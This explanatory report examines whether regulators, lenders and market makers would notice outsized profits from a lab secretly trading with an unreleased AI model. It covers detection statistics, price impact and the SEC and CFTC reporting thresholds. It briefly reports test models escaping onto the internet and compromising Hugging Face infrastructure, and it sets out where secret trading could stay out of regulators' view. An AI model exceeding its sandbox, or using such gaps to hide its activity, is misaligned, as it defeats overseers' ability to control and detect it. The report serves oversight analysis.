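# How conspicuous sudden, outsized trading profits become to regulators and counterparties

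## What it means for trading profits to be noticed

Sudden, outsized trading profits are gains much larger or faster than others would expect from a trader's capital, record and known methods. Trading leaves traces with the broker who takes the order, the exchange that matches it, the firm on the other side, the bank that lends the money, and the agencies that police the market, chiefly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the United States. Each sees a different part of the trading and worries about different things, so how conspicuous a profit is depends a good deal on who is looking.

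This report considers a case in which a few people at an AI company have a model far more capable than anything on sale, and nobody outside their circle knows about it. They, or the company itself, set up a trading operation, let the model choose the trades, and make a great deal of money within months. Would anyone outside notice? Would anyone with the power to demand answers do so, and would those answers lead to the model?

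Part of this case is already true. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Their existence is no secret, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills doesn't report the concealment or the brokerage account in this case.

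Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, gave a reason to expect both in a short social media post in March 2026. *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (gentic.news, 2026) quotes the post, in which he argued that the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI would be in the financial markets, "almost by definition". (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) He thought the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could", because trading would beat charging customers for access. Whoever forecasts prices better than everyone else can profit directly, without building a product or winning customers, and the advantage shrinks once others learn of it or catch up.

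In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) argues that foreseeing the crash was the easy part for the traders who bet against subprime mortgages before 2008. They paid for years to keep their positions open and depended on dealers' valuations. Michael Burry, the most famous of them, nearly lost the trade when his investors revolted. A superhuman model might be good at structuring trades as well as at forecasting, and might prefer bets that pay off in days. It would still need capital and counterparties, and often lenders, and the people who provide these might notice something.

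The length of a lab's lead also affects how visible its trading would be. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* puts as many as seven labs near the front, with added pressure from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. It expects labs with a narrow lead to be tempted to keep their best models for building their own products, a plan that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed. If leads are that narrow, a secret trading edge might last only months, and a lab trying to profit in that time would have to make large trades, which are easier to notice. Mollick's argument about incentives seems sound, but it isn't evidence that any lab has done this.

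Exclusive access to advanced AI worries people for reasons beyond fairness to other investors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists it among three developments that could let a very small group seize a state, because a few executives or officials could have superhuman help with strategy, weapons and hacking that nobody else has. Trading profits would give such a group money without its having to persuade investors or a legislature. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that developers typically announce a capability three to nine months after it first exists. It warns that under secrecy only a few dozen people would be checking whether the newest systems are trustworthy, and it proposes that developers publicly report their internal capabilities. Market surveillance could at best be a backstop to such reporting, helping outsiders learn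 of a model that its developer had not reported.

### Notice, inquiry and attribution

Trading profits can be "noticed" in three senses. **Notice** happens when someone outside the trading operation flags its profits or trades as unusual. **Inquiry** begins when a regulator, court, lender or anyone else with the power to demand answers starts asking for them. **Attribution** happens when an outsider correctly concludes that an undisclosed AI capability produced the profits.

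The case of Situational Awareness shows that trading profits can be noticed by someone with no power to compel an explanation, in this case a columnist named Brown. Situational Awareness was a hedge fund, a lightly restricted private fund for wealthy and institutional investors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ran it and bet on AI companies' shares with borrowed money. According to Brown, Aschenbrenner told investors on July 24, 2026 that the fund had returned 439% after fees in half a year. AI stocks were already falling, and the fund lost over two-thirds of its value, as Landymore (2026) relates in *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly*. On August 3, Brown called the 439% return a warning that people should have heeded and complained that the fund's lenders "stood aside on the way up".

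Three weeks later, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that the SEC had sent legal demands for information to major banks. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) names Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. According to Landymore, the agency wanted the timing of the fund's trades and the fund's communications with the banks about borrowing. Nobody had accused the fund of wrongdoing, and Parmar and colleagues note that such a probe can end without enforcement action.

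Brown attributes the return to borrowing and luck, and none of these reports suggests that a hidden model produced it. Because the inquiry surfaced after a spectacular loss, the example doesn't show whether a 439% gain alone would have brought subpoenas. In its statement, the fund listed "significant returns" among the things regulators would naturally examine, but its banks had just received subpoenas, so it had good reason to call the subpoenas routine.

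Even a thorough inquiry might not get as far as attributing the profits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, describes "asymmetric understanding", in which the other party cannot interpret an AI agent's decision rule at all because the rule doesn't translate into human concepts. With ordinary unequal information, one trader knows a fact that the other lacks, but both could discuss it. Brunnermeier's example is a 2016 match at the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake and whose value became clear only later.

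Brunnermeier offers this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and says that AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh such risks. An investigator can also attribute a trade to a model without understanding why the model made it, by establishing that a model existed and chose the trade. But from the trades alone, a strategy that nobody can interpret may look much like luck or trading on leaked information.

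### From order to settlement

Suppose the operation buys 10,000 shares of an American company at $100 each, for $1 million. It sends the order to a broker, a firm that trades on clients' behalf. The law requires the broker to run know-your-customer checks, so it knows who owns the account and where the money comes from. The broker passes the order to an exchange, or directly to a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the small gap between its two prices. The exchange sees the order's price, size and time and which broker sent it, but normally not the client's name.

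A market maker that sells to the trader sees an order without a name, but it notices when the price jumps after the sale, because it has lost money. If that keeps happening with orders from the same source, the market maker is dealing with someone who knows more than it does, a problem traders call adverse selection. Everyone else sees only a price and a quantity, which appear on the public data feed within seconds.

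A clearing house then steps between the two brokers and guarantees each the other's side of the trade. The trade settles on the next business day, when the shares and the money change hands. The clearing house deals with its member firms and offsets their trades against one another, so it mostly doesn't see individual clients.

Now suppose the operation buys options instead. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a set date. The operation pays $2 per share for the right to buy at $110 within a month. Each contract covers 100 shares, so 500 contracts cost $100,000 and give it the right to buy 50,000 shares.

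The order again goes through a broker, who knows the client, to an exchange, which generally does not. The seller is often a market maker, which would now lose money if the share price rose, so it usually buys some of the shares to protect itself. An option order can therefore also move the share price. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral against the seller's possible losses, and settles the payment the next business day. It also publishes the number of contracts outstanding for each strike price and expiration date. In a little-traded option, 500 new contracts may stand out, but the published figures don't include traders' names.

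Regulators can reconstruct much of this path. Brokers and exchanges report each step to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in listed stocks and options. SEC staff and the exchanges' own regulatory arms can use it to connect orders to accounts. The records cover what the operation did and when, but not its reasons.

If the operation uses leverage, meaning borrowed money or contracts with a similar effect, a lender becomes involved. With $1 million of its own and $1 million borrowed, the operation could buy 20,000 shares. Before interest, a 20% rise in the share price would earn it 40% on its own money, and a 20% fall would lose it 40%. Hedge funds usually borrow from a prime broker, a bank or broker that holds the fund's assets, lends it money and securities, and settles its trades. The prime broker requires margin, which is collateral against the loan, and demands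 more through margin calls as losses mount. Margin calls forced Situational Awareness to start selling, and the trading firm Citadel bought most of its listed shares, as Parmar and colleagues reported.

A prime broker can follow daily gains and losses on everything it finances, so it is one of the firms best placed to notice outsized profits. It also lends shares for short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. It may offer swaps too. In a common type, the broker pays the fund any gain on a share, and the fund pays the broker any loss, plus a fee. The fund never owns the share, but the broker often buys it as protection, in which case the broker's name appears on the shareholder list. If a fund uses several prime brokers, each sees only part of its trading.

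### Dollars, percentages, size and volume

"Large profits" can refer to quite different quantities. Take the two purchases above and suppose that the share stands at $120 a month later, when the options expire. Leaving out fees:

| | Shares | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Position size at the start | 10,000 shares, worth $1 million | rights over 50,000 shares, worth $5 million |
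| Volume traded at purchase | 10,000 shares | 500 contracts |
| Profit in dollars | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Percentage return | 20% | 400% |
| Result if the share stays at $100 | no gain or loss | loss of the whole $100,000 |

A 400% return impresses investors and journalists. The market maker who sold the options cares about dollars, and may have lost far less than the trader's $400,000 gain if it bought shares as protection. Lenders care most about the size of the position, because it determines how much they could lose. A large enough position also triggers official reports. Exchanges and regulators also watch volume. A firm that buys and sells the same shares all day can generate enormous volume while owning nothing at the close and earning very little.

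Large funds can also rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A fund that makes 4% on $10 billion earns $400 million from an unremarkable return. Situational Awareness kept a $5 billion stake in Anthropic which, as Brown notes, had no liquid market and no daily valuation. Gains on such a stake, however large, would not show up in trading volume.

### Skill, insider trading and manipulation

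Profiting from better analysis of public information than others have done is generally legal in the United States, whatever the size of the profit and whether a person or a machine did the analysis. A buyer who thinks a share is worth twice its price has no general duty to tell the seller.

Insider trading also requires material non-public information, meaning confidential facts that would move the price, and a breach of duty in trading on them. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printing-house employee who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents at work and bought their shares, because he owed the sellers no duty. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Court extended liability to many traders who owe the sellers no duty, ruling that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on confidential information in breach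 of a duty to its source.

Manipulation is a separate offence that doesn't require secret information. The manipulator deceives other traders or distorts the price, for instance by faking demand with orders they intend to cancel, or by spreading false news.

An AI developer that openly authorises its own model to trade on public data looks like any other skilled investor. An employee who does the same without the company's knowledge may be treated differently, because a prosecutor could argue that the model's forecasts are the employer's confidential information and that *O'Hagan* applies. If the developer's shares are listed, as Anthropic's now are, the existence of an unreleased model might also be material non-public information about the developer. Customers also type business secrets into these systems, and trading on those secrets could breach a duty to the customers.

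The people running a trading operation may not know whether their model used only public information. Brunnermeier recounts how OpenAI models under test in July 2026 exploited an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An operation that says its model used only public information would have to know what the model had read and done.

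If the claim holds up, though, and a market regulator finds no leak, breach of duty or deception, it has no violation of insider trading or manipulation law to pursue. It can close the file without learning what produced the analysis.

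## How unusual the profits look: returns, odds and size

An outsider who notices a large profit will want to know whether the trader was just lucky. The percentage return, the figure the news usually reports, is weak evidence against luck. If every bet is fairly priced and a trader can lose only the starting stake, the chance of multiplying that stake by K is at most 1 in K, however the trader arranges the bets. The options purchase described earlier returned 400%, which multiplies the stake by five, so up to one trader in five could do as well by luck. Luck could produce Situational Awareness's 439% return almost as often, and somewhat more often in a rising market.

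An assessor who has the daily returns can judge much better how unusual the profits are, because daily returns show how much the results varied. The standard measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government debt pays) divided by the volatility, or standard deviation, of returns. A fund that beats the risk-free rate by 30% a year with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 3, which is high. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) lists about thirty hedge fund indices from a database covering 2000 to 2011. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.28, and all but three were below 1.5.

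### How often luck would produce the record

Suppose a trader beats the risk-free rate by μ a year on average, with annual volatility σ. Over T years the excess returns add up to about μT. The ups and downs partly cancel, so the volatility of the total grows more slowly, to σ√T. Dividing one by the other gives the test statistic:

μT ÷ σ√T = (μ ÷ σ) × √T = annual Sharpe ratio × √(years traded)

The result is the number of standard deviations between the record and zero, the return above the risk-free rate that a trader with no skill should expect. The formula assumes that daily returns are independent of each other and roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

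Now imagine a million accounts whose owners have no skill at all. The normal distribution gives the number that would reach each record by luck:

| Annual Sharpe ratio | Time traded | Test statistic | Lucky accounts in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one year | 3.0 | about 1,350 |
| 3 | two years | 4.2 | about 11 |
| 10 | one quarter | 5.0 | about 0.3 |

A Sharpe ratio of 3 for a year would be remarkable in an account chosen at random, but a search of a million accounts will find over a thousand by chance. Nearly all of these will fail to repeat it in a second year. A Sharpe ratio of 10 is rarer still, even over just one quarter. The expected number in a million accounts is 0.3 if the assessor knows each account's true volatility, but two or three if the assessor has to estimate it from the quarter's 63 or so trading days.

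A million is the right number for a regulator that scans the whole market and picks out the best performers, but it is far too strict if the assessor had a reason to look at certain accounts before seeing their profits. Among 1,000 accounts belonging to employees of AI developers, for example, luck alone should bring one or two to a statistic of 3 in a year, so a dozen would be very hard to explain as luck. With a list of that size, an account with a Sharpe ratio of 3 needs just over one year, rather than about two and a half, before the assessor would expect luck to produce less than one record as good.

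An account whose returns would rarely arise by luck can still be more likely lucky than skilled. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list confusing these two probabilities among five common mistakes. If 100 of the million accounts truly have a Sharpe ratio of 3, about 50 of them will have reached a statistic of 3 after one year, alongside 1,350 lucky accounts. The chance that an account in that group is skilled is less than 4%. After two years, with the threshold raised to 4.2, the group holds about 50 skilled accounts and 11 lucky ones, so the chance is above 80%.

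### Minimum track record length

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, turned the test around and asked how long a record must be before an assessor can reject luck. Their formula also drops the assumption of normal returns. The number of returns needed is

n = 1 + [1 − γ₃·SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)·SR²] × [z ÷ (SR − SR*)]²

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period (such as a month), not annualised, and SR* is the benchmark it must beat, which is zero when testing for any skill. z depends on the confidence required and is 1.645 for 95%. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when returns include a few unusually large losses. The kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common (fat tails).

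According to López de Prado's tables, a trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 3 needs half a year of normally distributed monthly returns to show skill at 95% confidence, or ten months if the returns are moderately skewed and fat-tailed. With normally distributed daily returns, it takes less than four months. Establishing how skilled a trader is takes much longer. With the same skewed, fat-tailed monthly returns, it takes nearly five years to show that an observed Sharpe ratio of 2 reflects a true ratio above 1.

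These record lengths apply to an account the assessor picked in advance. If the assessor instead picks the best performer among a million accounts, z has to rise from 1.645 to about 4.75, which makes the required record roughly eight times as long.

López de Prado also gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If its returns were normally distributed, the formula would give 98% confidence that the fund had some skill. But it had a few severe losses, and allowing for them lowers the confidence to 91%. A third year of similar results would raise it to 95%.

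The correction works only if the severe losses are already in the record. Suppose a million unskilled accounts sell insurance against a rare event such as a market crash. Each month an account has a 99% chance of gaining 1% and a 1% chance of losing 99%, so on average it makes nothing. After two years, about 786,000 of the accounts will have gained exactly 1% every month. Their measured volatility is zero and their Sharpe ratio is infinite. No formula applied to these past returns can detect the risk of a crash, so the assessor has to look at what the account holds.

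Even very successful firms can suffer such losses. Jane Street, the market maker with the highest trading revenue on Wall Street, lost $15 billion in July 2026 on investments linked to AI shares and to Situational Awareness, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* (2026). The returns up to June alone would have given an assessor little warning.

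Returns often aren't independent either. A fund that holds assets without a daily market price may revalue them gradually, which spreads one large change over many days and makes its returns look smoother than they were. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, a statistic of 3 is equivalent to only about 2.4, and about 7,000 of the million unskilled accounts would reach 3. Turbulent days also tend to come in clusters. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the error in a Sharpe ratio that accounts for this clustering.

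Many of the accounts own the same popular shares, so their results aren't independent. The figure of 1,350 is an average, and the number of accounts that reach a statistic of 3 might range from almost none in a bad year for those shares to tens of thousands in a boom. A careful assessor therefore subtracts what the account would have earned from holding the market, or AI shares, with the same amount of borrowing.

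Selection can also happen before the assessor sees anything. A manager might start twenty funds, close the losers and advertise the winner. Even if the manager had no skill, the best of the twenty would, on average, show a Sharpe ratio of nearly 1.9 after a year. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) adjusts for the number of attempts and for fat tails, and Harvey (2013) gives a method for deciding how much to reduce a reported ratio. Both methods require the number of attempts, which an outsider often doesn't know. For profits already made, the assessor needs to count only the accounts that really traded, because searching old prices for a strategy that would have worked can produce an excellent simulated record but no profits.

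A record that passes all these tests may still be ordinary for its type of business, so the assessor has to know how the account trades before calling its results strange. The high-speed market maker Virtu disclosed, when it first filed to list its shares in March 2014, that it had lost money on one trading day out of 1,238. If its daily results were roughly normally distributed, that implies an annual Sharpe ratio of about 50. Market makers earn a tiny amount on each of a very large number of trades, and the gains and losses average out within the day. A Sharpe ratio of 10 would therefore be unremarkable for a firm like Virtu, though it would be odd for a fund that holds a few dozen stocks for weeks.

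### Price impact and the volume behind large profits

A $10,000 account can have the same Sharpe ratio as a $10 billion fund. The small account is much easier to run well, because a large buyer pushes the price up against itself. Researchers have found that this price impact follows a square-root law:

price impact ≈ constant × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

The constant is about 1. If a $100 stock typically moves 2% a day and a million shares trade daily, an order for 10,000 shares, or 1% of daily volume, moves the price by about 0.2%, or 20 cents. An order for 100,000 shares, or 10% of daily volume, moves it by about 0.63%, or 63 cents. The larger order has only about three times the impact, but the buyer pays the higher price on ten times as many shares. Because the price climbs as the order is filled, the average extra cost per share is two-thirds of the final impact.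 The total extra cost is about $1,300 for the small order and $42,000 for the large one.

The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Japan. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) surveyed the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange, using records that identify who placed each order. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) summarizes the result. The exponent stayed close to one-half, the value for a square root, even though some theories had predicted that it would vary from share to share with certain features of the order flow, and those features did vary.

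For the United States, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the law on Apple shares over 178 trading days. The square root fitted much better than a straight line, and better than a logarithm. Shuffling the direction of the trades reduced the link between orders and price moves to the level of chance. This evidence is weaker than Tokyo's because it covers only one share, and because the public data don't show which small trades belonged to the same large order, so the large orders had to be reconstructed. The study estimated the constant at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, which would make trading Apple cheaper than in the example above.

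Nobody has settled why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* argues for a mechanical cause. In the Tokyo data, each small piece of an order moves the price by an amount that grows with the square root of the piece's size, and the effect then fades gradually. Added together, the effects of a large order's pieces reproduce the law. If that is right, prices move against a large buyer even when nobody suspects it of having private information, and keeping a model secret does not avoid the cost.

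Price impact limits how much a forecast is worth. Suppose a trader knows for certain that the share in the example will rise by 1%. Buying more stays profitable until the trader's own orders have pushed the price up by that 1%, which happens at a quarter of the day's volume, or $25 million of shares. By then, price impact has taken away two-thirds of the gain, leaving about $83,000 even if selling costs nothing. For a giant company with $10 billion of shares changing hands each day, the same forecast is worth about $8.3 million, so making $1 billion would take 120 such trades and $300 billion of purchases. A lower constant would let the trader make more on each trade, but only by buying more. Even with no price impact, making $1 billion from 1% gains would take $100 billion of purchases.

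This is why large profits from small price moves usually come with large volume, which exchanges and market makers can see. It also helps explain why Renaissance Technologies, a quantitative investment firm, limits the size of its Medallion fund despite its famous returns.

Large price moves weaken the link between profit and trading volume. Someone who buys $1 billion of a share that then doubles makes $1 billion from one round of buying, perhaps spread over weeks. A model that could predict big moves months ahead would need to trade far less than one that predicted small moves by the hour. Its record would also be harder to judge, because a few big bets produce few independent results to test.

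Borrowing, by contrast, raises the percentage return, but the trader still has to buy the same number of shares to make the same dollar profit. The trade therefore adds just as much to exchange volume, and a lender now has a reason to watch it.

Options weaken the link further. In the earlier example, $100,000 of options earned $400,000, twice the profit on $1 million of shares. But buying options can also lead to trading in the shares. A market maker that sold options on 50,000 shares might hedge by buying a quarter of that number, or 12,500 shares, which is more than the 10,000 in the share purchase. And an order too small to notice in the share's volume can make up most of the day's trading in a little-traded option.

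### A newcomer among the largest trading firms

A watcher also needs to know what counts as a lot of money in this business. The table's 2025 figures come mostly from Sen (2026), who reported for Reuters from documents and unnamed sources. The total for XTX Markets, a London firm that trades by algorithm, comes from Chmiel's *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* (2026), which used the accounts filed for the firm's British companies. eFinancialCareers' *Pay at XTX Markets rose modestly for most employees* (2026) converts that total to dollars. For 2026, the table draws on Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026), *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026) and the Hedgeweek report on Hudson River's second quarter.

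| Firm | Trading revenue in 2025 | Reported for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | over $40 billion by mid-August |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion | $17.8 billion in the first half |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $7.3 billion in the second quarter |
| XTX Markets | $5.2 billion | no figure |

Optiver, a Dutch market maker, reported €4.6 billion for 2025, close to XTX's figure. Virtu made $2.4 billion, according to Finance Magnates' *Virtu Financial's Trading Income Jumps 34% in 2025 amid Market Volatility*. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich estimates that all non-bank trading firms together took in $114 billion and banks another $261 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026).

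These are revenues, from which the firms must pay staff and other costs. In the second quarter, Hudson River kept $7.4 billion of its $11.4 billion as net profit, and Citadel Securities kept $3.3 billion of its $7.3 billion. Some of the money also didn't come from trading in the usual sense. Sen notes that Jane Street's 2025 profits included gains on its stakes in private companies, including Anthropic.

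A newcomer that made $100 million in a year would earn less than a thousandth of what the non-bank firms took in, and its size alone would attract little attention. An unknown firm probably begins to stand out by size at about $1 billion a year. That is still under 1% of the total and well behind Virtu, but few independent trading firms make that much, and people in the industry would expect to have heard of one that did. At $5 billion, the newcomer would match XTX, which took about ten years to get there, and would be very hard to overlook.

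The same money would be much less visible inside an already large firm. Hudson River's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, an increase of over $8 billion, which the reports attributed to war in Iran and wild swings in technology shares. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) shows that Jane Street made $15.5 billion in revenue in the last three months of 2025. An extra $1 billion from a hidden model could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size. Heavy use of AI would not look suspicious either, since Hudson River openly says that it is rapidly expanding its computing capacity.

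A newcomer's revenue per employee might look unusual sooner than its total revenue. Jane Street, with 3,500 staff, took in about $11 million per employee in 2025. Ten people who made $1 billion would have taken in $100 million each, which is hard to explain by good market conditions. An outsider would first have to find out that there were only ten, though.

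## Which official reports a growing position triggers

US market regulators require reports based on how much a trader buys and sells, how much it holds, or how much money it manages. An unusually large profit does not trigger a report by itself, though a broker may file a suspicious activity report if something looks wrong. The lowest thresholds are around $20 million. An operation heading for $1 billion a year, the scale at which an unknown firm begins to stand out in the industry, would pass several of them early on.

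### Form 13H: $20 million of trading in a day

Large traders in US shares register with the SEC on Form 13H. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets the threshold at $20 million or 2 million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a calendar month. Databento, a market data company, still lists these figures.

Whether a trader must file the form depends on how much it trades, not how much it owns. A trader adds up all its purchases and sales of listed shares and options, across all its accounts, and may not subtract one from the other. Someone who buys $10 million of shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon has traded $20 million and must register. A firm with $5 million that buys and sells its whole portfolio every day will pass $200 million in a month.

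A trader who buys cheap options can have to register after spending relatively little. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017), a trader can value an option on a share at the price paid for it, but the share count includes every share the option covers. The 500 contracts in the earlier example therefore count as $100,000 and 50,000 shares. An order 40 times as large would reach 2 million shares at a cost of only $4 million.

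The trader must file "promptly", which normally means within ten days, according to Firstrade's *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*, a broker's help page. It must also update the form every year. The SEC gives the trader an identification number. The trader passes this to its brokers, who attach it to their records of its trades. If the SEC asks, brokers must have those records ready the morning after a trade. They also have duties towards customers who trade enough to qualify but haven't registered, such as keeping their names, addresses and tax numbers. The SEC enforces the rule, and several investment managers paid six-figure penalties in 2024 for failing to file, according to Schwab's *The Large Trader Rule*.

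The SEC could have a new operation's name and a list of its brokers within two weeks of its first big trading day. Registering wouldn't in itself draw attention, because it is routine for any sizeable firm. The form is confidential, omits holdings and profits, and doesn't cover futures, swaps or bonds. It is most useful to an official who already has a reason to look, because the identification number links the trader to its orders in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

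### Futures: daily reports to the CFTC

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. Traders use futures to bet on oil, gold, government bonds and stock indices, among other things. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, sets a reporting level for each product. The level is 350 contracts for crude oil, 200 for gold, and 25 for products without their own level. Each crude oil contract covers 1,000 barrels, so at $70 a barrel, 350 contracts cover $24.5 million of oil. The trader has to deposit only a fraction of that as margin.

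Once a trader's position in any one delivery month reaches the reporting level, the broker reports all of the trader's positions in that commodity to the CFTC. The broker files this report every business day, using positions at the previous close. The CFTC can also require the trader to complete Form 40, which asks who owns and controls the account.

CFTC staff can thus follow a large position from one day to the next and estimate what it has gained. No other US position report is as quick. The public sees only totals for broad categories of trader, without names, which the CFTC publishes each Friday with figures as of Tuesday. Because the reports cover only futures and related options, a trader's futures losses may offset gains on shares that the CFTC doesn't see.

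### Form 13F: $100 million of US holdings

An investment manager must file Form 13F, a public report, after controlling at least $100 million of certain US securities on the last trading day of any month. These are mainly listed shares and exchange-traded funds, plus some options and convertible bonds. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) explains that a manager that reaches the threshold once must make four quarterly filings, even if its holdings then shrink. The first covers holdings on December 31 and is due 45 days later.

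A new manager's first filing can therefore come more than a year after it reaches $100 million. If it reaches that threshold on January 30, 2026, the last trading day of that month, the filing is due on February 16, 2027, 382 days later. A manager that reaches it on December 31 has only 47 days. Either way, the filing lists what the manager held on December 31, so shares it bought in February and sold for a large profit in October will not appear.

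For each security, the form lists the number of shares and their market value, but not what the manager paid, so a reader can't calculate the profit. Comparing one quarter's filing with the next gives a rough idea of the gains of a manager that trades slowly, but is nearly useless for one that trades every day.

The form also leaves out short positions, options the manager has sold, swaps, futures, and shares that trade only abroad. Managers don't subtract short positions from the holdings they report, so a fund that owns $100 million of one chipmaker and has shorted $100 million of another will look as if it had only bought chip shares.

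Options that the manager has bought can instead make a position look too large, because the manager reports the value of the shares they cover. On the day of purchase, the $100,000 of options in the earlier example would appear as a $5 million position. A huge option position in a filing therefore doesn't show how much money the manager put at risk.

A manager can ask the SEC to keep a position out of the public version of the report, initially for up to a year, if it can show that disclosure would harm a continuing investment strategy.

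### Form PF: $150 million in private funds

Form PF covers hedge funds and other private funds. An SEC-registered adviser must file it if the adviser and its affiliates manage at least $150 million in such funds at the end of their financial year. Assets bought with borrowed money count towards the total. Most advisers file once a year, within 120 days of the year's end. Those managing at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds count as large hedge fund advisers and must file in more detail within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The readers are the SEC, the CFTC and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole.

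Form PF is the only report covered here that includes a fund's returns, so it is the most likely to show regulators that a fund's profits are extraordinary. But its urgent reports are for problems. For example, a large hedge fund adviser has to report within 72 hours if one of its bigger funds loses 20% in ten business days or defaults on a margin call. The adviser can report a 20% gain over the same period in its routine filing.

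A fund can collapse before its report is due. Large hedge fund advisers had until the end of August 2026 to report on the quarter that ended in June. Situational Awareness, whose 439% return would have belonged in such a report, had collapsed by then.

In April 2026 the two commissions proposed collecting much less information. The SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026) would raise the filing threshold from $150 million to $1 billion, and the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Situational Awareness's $5 billion stake in Anthropic would be more than three times the current threshold for a large adviser, but half the proposed one.

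The commissions had not adopted the proposal by August 31, 2026, when the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) described them as still considering public comments. The same document postponed a set of more detailed questions to July 1, 2027. The commissions had adopted those questions in 2024, but no adviser has had to answer them yet. The Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a hedge fund trade group, takes the new date as a sign that final rules will come before the end of June 2027, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027* (2026).

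The case for the cuts rests on how little of the money would drop out of view. Mayer Brown's *SEC and CFTC Propose Sweeping Amendments to Form PF* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the commissions' estimates:

| | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers who must file | 70% | 40% |
| Private fund assets covered | 96% | 94% |
| Advisers who must file as large hedge fund advisers | 26% | 9% |
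| Hedge fund assets covered by those large advisers | 92% | 81% |

SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued in the agency's press release that earlier changes to the form had distracted advisers from investing, often without a matching benefit to regulators. Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Amendments to Private Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that another commissioner, Hester Peirce, regards the proposal as a minimum and invited suggestions for more cuts.

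The commissions acknowledged that if something serious happens in the markets before July 2027, the delay will leave regulators without the information that the 2024 questions would have given them.

The higher thresholds would hamper a search for unusual profits more than the table suggests. Counting assets makes sense for monitoring threats to the financial system, because the largest funds pose most of the threat, but a newcomer with extraordinary returns is likely to start among the smaller funds. Suppose a fund begins the year with $200 million, borrows nothing and makes 300%, ending the year with $800 million. If its adviser manages nothing else, the adviser must report those returns today but would file nothing under the proposal.

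The proposal would also drop a question, added in 2024, about the volatility of daily returns. Regulators could have used the answers to estimate a fund's Sharpe ratio. According to Latham & Watkins, the reasons for dropping the question are that it is operationally difficult and of limited use for funds whose assets rarely trade. That objection is fair for a fund full of private loans but weak for one that trades listed shares every day.

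### Schedules 13D and 13G: more than 5% of a company

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed US company's voting shares must publicly disclose the stake. That threshold is $30 million for a company worth $600 million and $10 billion for one worth $200 billion, so a trader that favours small companies will reach it much sooner.

An investor who may want to influence the company files Schedule 13D within five business days. It identifies the buyer, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase, and lists the buyer's trades in the shares over the previous 60 days. A passive investor can file the shorter Schedule 13G instead, generally also within five business days. Banks, registered advisers and some other institutions have longer, typically until 45 days after the end of the quarter. The SEC set these shorter deadlines in 2024.

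Options to buy shares that can be exercised within 60 days count as if the investor already owned the shares. Swaps that pay out only in cash generally don't count. British rules are stricter. They require the first disclosure at 3% of a company's votes, and they count cash-settled contracts.

### Short positions

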